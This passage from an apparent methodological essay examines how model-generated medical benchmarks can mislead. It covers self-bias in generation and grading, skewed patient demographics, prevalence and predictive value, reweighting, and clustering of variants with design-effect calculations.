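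These are good results for comparing models, but they don't rule out a blind spot that every model shares. If all the generators leave out the same hard patients, every tested model's accuracy rises. The relative scores may hardly change, so self-bias can be close to zero even when every score is inflated. The correlation with human-written tests can also stay high.

### Test questions and grading

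Xu and colleagues separated two sources of bias, the test questions and the grading. For each of four languages with relatively little text online, three models wrote 200 passages, and all three translated them into English. In one version, the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations, and in the other, an independent translation metric, MetricX-QE, graded them.

The researchers measured self-bias as each model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A negative number means the model placed higher on its own test than on the others.

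| Model | Own passages, independent grading | Own passages, own grading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

Each of the three models ranked itself first on average when it both wrote the passages and graded the translations, and at most one of those rankings can be right. Self-grading increased the bias for all three, especially for Claude Opus 4. The comparison uses the other models' rankings in place of human judgements, so each model's true quality is uncertain.

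Making the passages more diverse only partly reduced the self-bias. On the independent metric, using the 50 most varied of each model's 200 passages instead of 50 random ones changed the bias from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. In a test with English chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, but GPT-4.1's was still −0.205.

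Self-bias also occurs outside translation and maths. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, found that evaluations of search systems were biased when language models wrote the queries, judged the relevance of the results, or did both.

The medical experiments on self-bias mostly concern grading. In *CLExEval* (2026), HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a specialised medical model, gave its own answers an average score of 0.882, while other models gave them 0.786. GPT-4o-mini gave its own answers 0.907, compared with 0.856 from other models. Both gaps suggest self-preference, but they could also arise if the two models grade all answers generously.

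*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses that problem by measuring generosity separately and changing the grader while holding the medical answer fixed. It also tests single questions and conversations of two to eight turns. Physicians have not finished their blinded review, so the experiment can't yet show which rankings agree best with clinical experts.

Neither medical experiment had a model write the patient cases. The experiments are useful warnings for benchmarks with long answers, which need a grader's judgement, but they provide little evidence about TRINDS, where the grader only has to compare disease names.

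### Evidence that larger models are less biased

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a more reassuring 2024 study by Maheshwari and colleagues, in which smaller models favoured data they had generated themselves but larger models did not. If this pattern holds, self-bias might disappear as models improve.

In the translation results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 all showed self-bias in languages they wrote poorly, even though they were among the strongest models of their time. This suggests that the explanation may be how well a model handles the particular task rather than its size. If so, a current model could write varied cases of pneumonia but repetitive cases of a rare tropical disease.

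Some generated benchmarks also agree well with human-written ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* reports a correlation of 0.967 between the scores of 12 models on a generated benchmark and on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Yuan and colleagues later used the same generation method and found an average correlation of 0.682 with MMLU-Pro. That average covers different generators and randomly chosen groups of models, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the results show that a generated benchmark can rank models well with one generator and much less well with others.

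### A filter from another company

Using a different company's model as the filter should avoid exact self-preference, but the evidence suggests it doesn't make the filter independent. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. The average rate of agreement was 60%, so using models from different companies removed very little of it. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, and sharing an underlying design added another 7.6.

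Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how such similarities affect grading. They measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. A κ of 0 means the two models being compared agree no more than their accuracies predict, and a positive κ means their errors overlap more than expected. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so two models that are nearly undecided between the same options count as similar.

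Nine models then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Better models also tend to resemble good graders, so Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

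These graders are old by late 2026. The same study found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, so newer models won't necessarily be more independent, though that trend may not have continued. The results also come from marking exam answers, and a filter that checks whether a patient could exist may make quite different errors.

Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models from two vendors and found that both kinds of judge tended to get the same judgements wrong. The experiment can't show why. The judges may have learned from similar data, they may have interpreted the instructions more literally than the human raters did, or the raters may have disagreed among themselves on those judgements.

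A developer could combine several filters and discard a case only if most of them reject it. This protects against errors peculiar to one model, but not against errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models in the vote may explain part of the shortfall.

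Clinicians are a more independent check, though perhaps not completely so. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that models trained on medical writing may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. For instance, both can settle too early on a first impression. That doesn't prove they fail on the same patients, and many errors have different causes, such as fatigue in doctors and sensitivity to the order of information in models.

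### When the bias lowers the score

Shared blind spots need not favour every tested model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because they repeated some of its mistakes, while more accurate models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers when the key was wrong. An old filter could have a similar effect if it keeps cases with wrong labels, because a much better model from 2026 would name the right disease and lose the mark.

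Developers can also select questions because a model fails them. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 7,010 mistakes from medical conversations and turned them into single questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 3,390 of these mistakes, and medical experts validated 211 distinct ones for the final benchmark. GPT-5 was still among the three best models on it, with at least 39% of answers correct, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large scored 15% or less. The selection lowered GPT-5's absolute score but did not put it behind those older models.

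In FBRT-LLM, Med-PaLM 2 wrote the candidate questions, filtered them and answered those that remained, so the same blind spots could affect all three steps. The seeds were the model's own known failures, which should make it look worse, but its choices as generator and filter could make it look better. Med-PaLM 2 did not grade its own answers, so the benchmark avoids the large grading bias found for Claude Opus 4 in the translation experiment.

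Selecting failures seems to have kept some of its effect. Physicians found bias more often in Med-PaLM 2's answers to FBRT-LLM than in its answers to HealthSearchQA, a set of ordinary health questions, but health equity experts found it about equally often in both. Pfohl and colleagues found that the rates for FBRT-LLM were similar to or lower than those for 150 questions people had written from the same seeds, depending on the kind of bias.

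A shared blind spot could explain the lower rates, since Med-PaLM 2 may have written fewer questions that exposed its weaknesses or discarded more of those that did. A simpler explanation is that people wrote their questions in three rounds and read Med-PaLM 2's answers after each round to improve the next one. They could therefore learn which questions led to poor answers, while the automatic pipeline wrote its questions without that feedback.

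The seeds may also overstate how often the model fails. A question qualified as a seed if even one physician reported bias, so some seeds were probably included because of an unusually strict rating. Similar new questions would draw fewer reports of bias even with a perfect generator and filter. This affects the human-written questions too, and it makes the drop in reported bias from seeds to rewrites a poor measure of what Med-PaLM 2 left out.

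## How expansion and filtering distort prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a disease at a given time. A benchmark's counterpart is the share of its queries about each disease, which the developer can choose freely. Even if the generator, the filter and the tested model had no blind spots in common, the score could mislead because the benchmark's patients differ from the target population in

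- how common each disease is, P(*d*);
- who has it, P(*c* | *d*); or
- how it presents in those people, P(*s* | *d*, *c*).

As before, *d* is the disease, *c* the patient's circumstances and *s* the symptoms. The chance of meeting a particular kind of case is the product of the three:

P(*d*, *c*, *s*) = P(*d*) × P(*c* | *d*) × P(*s* | *d*, *c*)

Correcting one of these factors doesn't correct any errors in the other two. For example, a benchmark could contain the right number of heart attacks, but nearly all the patients could still be men, or every patient could have crushing chest pain.

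### Equal numbers for every disease

Each large TRINDS set has about fifty variants of every seed, however common the disease is. This is a sound way to find out which diseases a model handles badly, because a sample of 2,600 cases drawn in their real proportions would probably include no cases of a disease that accounts for one in 10,000.

The average over such a set measures performance on a typical disease rather than a typical patient. Asiedu and colleagues found that Gemini did best on widespread or distinctive diseases, such as trachoma, HIV and rabies, and worst on diseases that are less common or have common symptoms, such as tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is far more common than rabies, so a clinic that sees many tuberculosis patients could find the model right much less often than the benchmark average suggests.

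Every patient in the set also has a tropical or infectious disease, and the prompt describes the tested model as an expert in such diseases. A model that diagnosed one of these diseases in everyone with a fever would lose no marks for doing so, as long as it picked the right disease for the patients in the set.

### Moving the patients to San Francisco

In TRINDS, the generator mainly determines who has each disease, and it was instructed to choose places where the disease is common. The filter checks only that the patient could exist and that the symptoms match, so it cannot correct for the fact that nearly all the patients live in such places.

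Gemini's accuracy generally fell on the San Francisco variants, which give some idea of what this leaves out. Asiedu and colleagues also changed the patients' location in the shorter descriptions that included one. Accuracy fell least when the query gave general symptoms, specific symptoms and risk factors, and fell more when one kind of symptom was missing.

This pattern is partly reasonable, since location should matter less when the symptoms strongly favour one disease. The experiment shows that the model uses location, but not whether it does so appropriately, because some of the old labels may be wrong in San Francisco.

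Location helps when it points to the right disease. Gemini scored 46.8% from the symptoms alone and 61.5% from the full description, and it did best with symptoms, location and risk factors but no age or gender. In a set drawn only from high-incidence places, the location is nearly always a helpful clue, so the set can't distinguish a model that weighs the symptoms carefully from one that relies heavily on a province's name.

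Asiedu and colleagues warn that the difference matters when a model detects a user's location automatically. Someone who asks about a fever from a phone in San Francisco may have returned from Uganda last week. A high-incidence set would also hide the opposite mistake of diagnosing sleeping sickness in someone from Uige who has influenza.

To test for both mistakes, a benchmark must include travellers with the disease and residents without it. Changing the patients' location without mentioning any travel produces neither kind of case.

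### Who gets which disease, according to the models

A generator can also distort the mix of patients without being told to. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 conditions and compared the patients with US prevalence figures. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black and 835 were women. Where GPT-4 gave a gender, 97% of its patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. Both diseases are more common in women, but not to that extent.

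GPT-4 exaggerated some real differences between groups and also introduced false ones. The patients it described with COVID-19 and colon cancer were mostly men, although both diseases affect the sexes about equally. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider the disease's demographic prevalence, the mix of patients barely changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it included too many women and Black patients for every disease.

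GPT-4 is now a very old model, but *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two reasoning models. The study generated 36,000 descriptions for the same 18 conditions and counted a condition as seriously misrepresented if a group's share was more than 20 percentage points off.

| Model | Median excess of Black patients | Conditions seriously off for at least one race | Conditions seriously off for gender |
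|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 points | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which used slightly different prompts, so the table is better evidence that the problem persisted than that it got worse. Docking and colleagues also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, in which the model chose patients on the basis that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures.

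This may be because a generator usually writes one case at a time. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, the most likely patient is a woman, and a model that always picks the most likely patient will write only female patients. Each choice is defensible on its own, but the resulting set leaves out the men who have the disease.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models almost always assigned female sex to psychiatric patients, although women with depression or anxiety outnumber men by only about 1.5 or 2 to 1.

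Telling a model to follow the real proportions doesn't seem to be enough. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) gave that instruction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases, and the racial mix differed significantly from the real one for every model and disease. A more reliable method would be to draw each patient's age, sex and race at random from published frequencies, then have the model write a case for that patient.

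The skew also appears in Chinese models and in traits other than race. According to *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, cases written by three Chinese models had too many patients who were male, Han, highly educated or well paid. In one model's cases, 79.2% of patients with hypertension were male, compared with 42.4% in national data.

### From a skewed mix to a skewed score

As with discarded cases, a skewed patient mix changes the average score only if the tested model diagnoses some groups better than others. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) examined both the patient mix and differences in diagnosis between men and women. GPT-4 overrepresented men in the cases it wrote for 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by an average of 30 percentage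 points. For heart failure, 90% of its patients were men, although the real share is about half. The newer GPT-4o overrepresented men for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, and women for the other four.

Krieger and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the notes of 50 real patients, describing each patient once as a man and once as a woman. It ranked the correct diagnosis significantly lower for the woman in eight cases and for the man in three. Most of the differences were small, and the notes came from one hospital. But if a benchmark contains too few women and the tested model is slightly worse at diagnosing them, the score will be slightly too high.

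Suppose a model is right about 85% of men and 80% of women with heart failure. Its accuracy is 82.5% in a population that is half women, but 84.5% on a benchmark that is 90% men.

A model that writes stereotyped cases doesn't necessarily make stereotyped diagnoses. Xing and Gouliev found no significant racial differences in how GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 ranked diagnoses, even though both wrote cases with the wrong racial mix. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, the text-only tests of GPT-5 also showed no significant differences in accuracy by race, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small ones. So a skewed mix may have little effect on a current model's overall score. But it makes it harder to check whether the model performs equally well across groups, because a set of fifty heart failure cases that is 90%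 men includes only five women.

### What a filter adds

None of these experiments had a model filter the cases, so the effect of a filter with the same picture of the disease has to be worked out. Let *g* be the share of candidates from the stereotyped group, and let *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> be the filter's acceptance rates for that group and for everyone else. After filtering,

odds of the stereotyped group = *g* / (1 − *g*) × *a*<sub>1</sub> / *a*<sub>2</sub>

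Suppose 70% of the patients with a disease are women, but the generator makes 900 of 1,000 candidates women. The filter accepts 95% of the women but only 60% of the men, because it rates men with this disease as less plausible. That leaves 855 women and 60 men. The share of men falls from 30% in reality to 10% after generation and 6.6% after filtering.

In this example, the generator causes most of the distortion, and an unbiased filter would not have corrected it. Replacing rejected candidates until fifty are accepted wouldn't correct it either, because only about three of the fifty cases would be men.

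The TRINDS filter is less likely to introduce this bias because it checks the patient separately from the match between symptoms and disease. However, the symptom check uses the whole query, so the patient's sex or location could still influence the result. A single prompt to judge whether this patient would plausibly have this disease would encourage the bias much more directly.

A filter that checks cases one at a time also can't detect which patients are missing. Keough (2026) demonstrated this in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* with the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini, completed it 28,800 times as people of different races, incomes, genders and relationship statuses. Keough compared the results with those of a large US health survey.

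Individually, the answers made sense. A score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression, and it should normally come with a marked low mood or loss of interest. Of the simulated patients who scored that high, 97.3% met this rule. But the group as a whole looked nothing like the US population:

| | Simulated patients | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 or more | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Score from 5 to 9 | 55.3% | 15.4% |
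| Score of 20 or more | None of 14,400 | 0.6% |

The table covers only the cisgender patients, because the survey has no figures for transgender people. A random sample of 14,400 adults would include about 85 with a score of 20 or more. The models produced 16 such scores in the whole experiment, all for transgender patients.

Part of this may come from the prompt, which encouraged typical answers by telling the models to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group. The survey also used interviewers, and people may admit to fewer symptoms in an interview than in writing. Keough tested one formal rule and had no clinicians review the cases, so the 97.3% doesn't measure how convincing a doctor would find them. But no filter could have restored the severely depressed patients, because filters only remove cases.

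The models also got the racial differences wrong, but in a different direction from GPT-4's patient descriptions. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey, whereas the models scored them 0.13 points lower on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Models can therefore exaggerate a real difference between groups in one task and erase one in another, so a developer can't correct for "stereotyping" without measuring it.

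### Prevalence and predictive value

The share of patients who have a disease matters most when a model has to pick them out from others. Suppose that a triage model flags patients who may have a certain disease. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly leaves unflagged, is also 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease:

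PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For 10,000 patients, the results are as follows.

| Prevalence | Flagged, with the disease | Flagged, without it | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 18.2% | 1,638 | 818 | 66.7% |
| 7.5% | 675 | 925 | 42.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

The model is right about 90% of patients in every row, so its accuracy does not reflect the change. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease could truthfully report that nine in ten alarms were correct, but in a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, eleven in twelve alarms would be false.

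The middle rows use the shares of people scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-8 in Keough's simulation and in the real survey. A model screening for these people would seem to give mostly correct alarms in the simulated population, but more than half of its alarms would be false in the real one.

A PPV of 8% may be acceptable for triage. Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged patients have the disease, and if the next step for flagged patients is a cheap blood test, testing twelve people to find one case may be worthwhile. The same PPV would be unacceptable if every flagged patient had surgery.

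Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the mix of patients, through the spectrum bias described earlier. If a filter removes the patients who are easily mistaken for having the disease, a model could have a specificity of 90% on the benchmark but 80% in the clinic. At a prevalence of 1%, this would reduce the PPV from 8.3% to 4.3%.

TRINDS can't be used to calculate a positive predictive value (PPV) for a general clinic. The calculation needs patients with none of the listed diseases, and every patient in the set has at least one.

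### Deliberate enrichment

Some benchmarks, including EquityMedQA, overrepresent difficult queries on purpose. Pfohl and colleagues report that health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA questions (95% confidence interval 10.8% to 14.1%), compared with 3.0% (2.0% to 4.1%) for the ordinary health searches in HealthSearchQA. Physicians found bias in 14.1% of the EquityMedQA answers.

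This enrichment helps people find and fix failures because experts have to read far fewer answers. To collect 100 biased answers at these rates, they would have to read about 800 answers to EquityMedQA questions, but more than 3,300 answers to ordinary searches.

The 12.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often users would get a biased answer, because it depends on how many difficult questions the developers included. No one can convert it into a real rate without knowing how often people ask questions like those in EquityMedQA. The 3.0% figure is closer to a rate in ordinary use, though it describes only one sample of searches.

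### Reweighting to known frequencies

If the real frequencies are known, a developer can keep equal numbers per disease for testing and correct the average afterwards. Let *A*<sub>*k*</sub> be the model's accuracy in group *k*, and π<sub>*k*</sub> that group's share of the target population. The reweighted score is

*A* = Σ π<sub>*k*</sub> *A*<sub>*k*</sub>

This is equivalent to giving each case a weight of π<sub>*k*</sub> / *q*<sub>*k*</sub>, where *q*<sub>*k*</sub> is the group's share of the benchmark. Take a clinic that sees three diseases:

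| Disease | Share of benchmark | Share of clinic's patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One third | 70% | 60% |
| B | One third | 25% | 80% |
| C | One third | 5% | 95% |

Reweighting by the clinic's disease frequencies lowers the score from 78.3% to 66.8%, because the model is least accurate on the disease the clinic sees most. Reporting accuracy separately for each disease lets another clinic reweight the same results with its own frequencies.

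Reweighting fails if the filter has removed a group entirely, because calculating the weight means dividing by the group's share of the benchmark, which is zero. Suppose 4% of patients are travellers, the filter rejects all of them, and the model is right about 85% of residents. Its overall accuracy must then lie between 81.6%, if it would get every traveller wrong, and 85.6%, if it would get every traveller right. That range may be narrow enough for some purposes, but the model's accuracy on travellers could be anything from 0% to 100%.

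Removing only part of a group causes a less obvious error. In the first section's example, discarding half of the travellers raised the model's measured accuracy on them from 65% to 80%. Giving the remaining travellers their proper weight of 4% produces an overall score of 84.8%, still above the true 84.2%, because reweighting doesn't correct the 80%. Reweighting works only if the cases left in a group resemble the ones the filter discarded, but a plausibility filter is likely to have kept the most typical ones.

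Small groups also make the result unstable. If three men among fifty patients have to represent the 30% of real patients who are men, a wrong answer about one of them lowers the score for that disease by ten points.

Finally, the frequencies may not be available. A 2022 US survey gave the PHQ-8 to 27,651 adults and also tested questions about gender identity, but Keough explains that no public file contains both. Separate figures for race and income may also not be enough. In Keough's simulation, a correction based on each characteristic alone was about 0.4 points too high or too low for some combinations.

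### Comparing a benchmark with a population

Developers could at least report which patients a benchmark contains. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* for 18,707 queries from six public benchmarks of consumer health questions. They used GPT-5.2 to sort the queries by features such as age group, condition and purpose. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 and found 97% of the model's labels reasonable.

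| Kind of query | Share of benchmark queries | Share of US office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 39 queries concerned malaria and 25 concerned tuberculosis, diseases that together kill more than 1.8 million people a year. Just 4.6% of all queries mentioned a patient over 65, and 6.4% mentioned a child.

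Office visits are an imperfect standard, because people may ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't take to a doctor and have no reason to ask it for a vaccination. The age figures also count as a standard adult anyone who doesn't mention an age, so they must miss some older people. Rajkomar and colleagues did not test whether models do worse on the rare kinds of query. They argue that the benchmarks provide too little evidence to tell. They propose that every health benchmark publish a profile of its queries, as clinical trials report who took part.

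Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, go a step further and define a distance between a benchmark *D* and a reference population *R*:

DemoGap(*D*, *R*) = Σ α<sub>ℓ</sub> ‖*p*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*D*) − *p*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*R*)‖<sub>1</sub>

Here ℓ runs over fields such as age, gender and language, *p*<sub>ℓ</sub> lists the share of patients in each category, and α<sub>ℓ</sub> is the importance of the field. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In the filter example, women made up 93.4% of the cases instead of 70%, and men 6.6% instead of 30%. The gap for gender is therefore 0.234 + 0.234, or about 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 2.

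The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the hospital records that Bazgir and colleagues used, race was unknown for 64.7% of patients. If "unknown" counts as a category, a benchmark that stated everyone's race would have a gap of at least 1.29 for race, even if its racial mix matched the patients' exactly. That gap would be a fair criticism of a benchmark meant to resemble messy records, but not of one meant to represent the patients themselves.

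Making individual cases more useful can make the patient population less realistic. In the original benchmark, 38.9% of the synthetic patients had too little information for a model to use, compared with 30.5% of patients in the real records. A revision filled in the missing details and reduced the share to 3.1%. The revised cases were more detailed, but the original benchmark was closer to the hospital's patients on the aggregate measures.

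A small gap on each field doesn't guarantee a realistic benchmark either. A benchmark could have 500 patients with heart attacks, all men, and 500 with depression, all women. If the reference population is also half men and half women, the gender gap is zero, even though the benchmark has no women with heart attacks and no men with depression. Bazgir and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing patients within subgroups, which for a diagnostic benchmark would mean calculating the gap separately for each disease.

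## Why thousands of variants may carry the information of a few dozen cases

A benchmark can hold much less information than its number of queries suggests. All the variants of a seed share a disease, a label and often most of their symptoms. If a model recognises sleeping sickness in one variant of a seed, it will probably recognise it in most of the others, so the fiftieth variant adds little information beyond the first few. Statisticians call such a group of related cases a cluster.

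### The design effect

Let *m* be the number of variants per seed, and let *r* be the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same seed. If *r* is 0, those results are no more alike than results on different seeds. If *r* is 1, the model always gets every variant of a seed right or every variant wrong. Clustering multiplies the variance of the average score by the design effect:

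design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

effective sample size = number of queries / design effect

The demographic set in TRINDS has 2,635 queries from 52 seeds, so *m* is about 50.7. The table shows what different values of *r* would mean for a model that scores 60%.

| *r* | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,635 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 442 | ±4.6 points |
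| 0.3 | 15.9 | 166 | ±7.5 points |
| 0.5 | 25.8 | 102 | ±9.5 points |
| 1 | 50.7 | 52 | ±13.3 points |

These values of *r* are only illustrations. Asiedu and colleagues do not report the correlation, and they did not release the full dataset with their paper, so outsiders can't calculate it.

Adding more variants per seed barely increases the effective sample size. As *m* grows, it approaches the number of seeds divided by *r*, which is 104 when *r* is 0.5. Doubling the variants of every seed would raise the effective sample size from 102 to 103, while doubling the number of seeds would raise it to 204. The formula also assumes equal numbers of variants per seed, so it overstates the effective sample size for a set like FBRT-LLM, where some seeds have far more surviving variants than others.

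Nearly every disease in the benchmark has only one expert-written patient behind its fifty variants, and another expert's patient with the same disease might be much easier or harder for the model. A developer might object that the 52 seeds aren't a sample of anything, because the benchmark is only about these diseases. That would be a good reason to ignore the differences between diseases, but the variation between patients with the same disease would remain.

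### Measured correlations

Researchers have measured clustering in several other tests, though none of them consists of rewritten patient cases. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which contains each maths problem in ten languages. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, so *r* is about 0.28. The same calculation gives roughly 0.1 and 0.5 for two reading tests with several questions about each passage. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when models mention individual people, found an *r* of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

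*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), from industrial maintenance, is the closest match to TRINDS in structure. De Silva, Patel and colleagues generated 5,180 questions from 118 expert-written rules about which fault to look for when sensors give certain readings. They report an average *r* of 0.896 and an effective sample size of about 130.

That correlation of 0.896 looks much too high. It would mean that each model got almost all the questions from a given rule right or almost all of them wrong, but only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model had a score of exactly 0% or 100%. The confidence intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculated by rule were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies an *r* of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The 0.896 may instead measure how reliably a rule's average score distinguishes it from other rules,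 which is always higher than the correlation between single questions.

If *r* in TRINDS is between 0.2 and 0.3, the 2,635 demographic variants carry about as much information as 170 to 240 independent cases. The true *r* could well be higher, because these variants keep the seed's symptoms. The semantic variants change the symptoms, so their results are probably less alike and each one may add more information.

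Running the same query several times, as Asiedu and colleagues did with five runs per query, adds even less information. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, 225 short scenarios produced 6,750 answers per model, and treating every answer as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

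### Intervals that ignore the seeds

Gemini Ultra scored 61.5% on 52 seeds, with a margin of error of about 13 points if each seed counts once. If each of the five runs per seed counted as a separate case, the margin would appear to be 6 points. Asiedu and colleagues compared results with Student's *t*-tests, which assume independent observations, and they don't mention adjusting for seeds.

Pfohl and colleagues state that they "do not account for the nested structure of the datasets" in their intervals for EquityMedQA. This matters most for the hand-written counterfactual set, where the 102 question pairs analyzed came from only eight templates. Physicians rated each pair three times and reported bias in 12.7% of their ratings, with a 95% interval of 9.2% to 16.0%. That is about as wide as the interval would be for 306 independent ratings. If the correlation among ratings from the same template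 were 0.3, the interval would be about three and a half times as wide, from roughly 0% to 25%.

Intervals that are too narrow can make chance differences look real, and they can also make a finding of "no significant difference" seem more reassuring than it is. Suppose half of a benchmark's 52 seeds describe diseases of children and half describe diseases of adults, with 50 variants of each seed. A model scores 62% on the children and 60% on the adults. If we treat all the queries as independent, the gap is 2 points, plus or minus 3.8, which seems to rule out a gap of more than 6 points. With an *r* of 0.5, the difference is still not significant, but the margin is about 19 points, so we can't rule out a gap of 20 points.

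### Comparisons within a seed

The race and gender comparisons in TRINDS have a better design. Every seed appears once for each group, with 53 queries per group, so a hard disease is equally hard for both sides of the comparison. Researchers can then analyse the change within each seed, and most of the variation between diseases cancels out. For two models or two groups of patients, A and B,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

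If a model scores about 60% on both groups, the margin of error for the difference is 18.7 points when the groups contain unrelated cases. Pairing the two versions of each seed reduces the margin to 5.9 points if their results have a correlation of 0.9. Because this correlation makes the comparison more precise, even though it makes an average less precise, applying the usual design effect here would adjust the margin in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparisons of models on the same prompts.

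Even so, 53 pairs are too few to show that a model treats two groups equally. Suppose that changing the patients from men to women turns four right answers into wrong ones and one wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy falls by 5.7 points, but an exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.38. TRINDS found no significant difference by race or gender, which makes a very large gap unlikely for these seeds, but a gap of several points is still possible.

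Writing many pairs from each seed would bring back some of the clustering. If a model does worse on women only when they have heart attacks, every pair of heart attack cases will show the same gap. Such differences are often only weakly correlated, but even a weak correlation can matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 categories. For the third and fourth models, the correlation within categories was only 0.0002, yet the design effect was 1.19.

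Clustering can also change how convincing a ranking looks. De Silva and colleagues first calculated ratings for their models by resampling individual questions. Claude Opus 4.6 rated higher than GPT-5.4, and their intervals didn't overlap. But when the researchers paired the results by rule, they couldn't distinguish between any of the top three models.

### Calculating an interval by seed

A clustered standard error avoids having to estimate *r*. Let *s*<sub>*ic*</sub> be the score on variant *i* of seed *c*, *s̄* the average score and *n* the number of queries. Miller's formula is equivalent to

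SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ<sub>*c*</sub> ( Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*s*<sub>*ic*</sub> − *s̄*) )² )

The formula adds up the deviations within each seed before squaring them. Suppose the average score is 60% and the model gets all 50 variants of one seed right. Each variant's score is 0.4 above the average, so the deviations add up to 20 and the seed contributes 400 to the sum. An ordinary standard error squares each deviation first, so the same seed contributes 8. For a comparison of two models, the formula uses the difference between their scores on each query.

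Another method is to resample whole seeds:

1. Draw 52 seeds at random from the original 52, allowing repeats.
2. Include every variant of each seed drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
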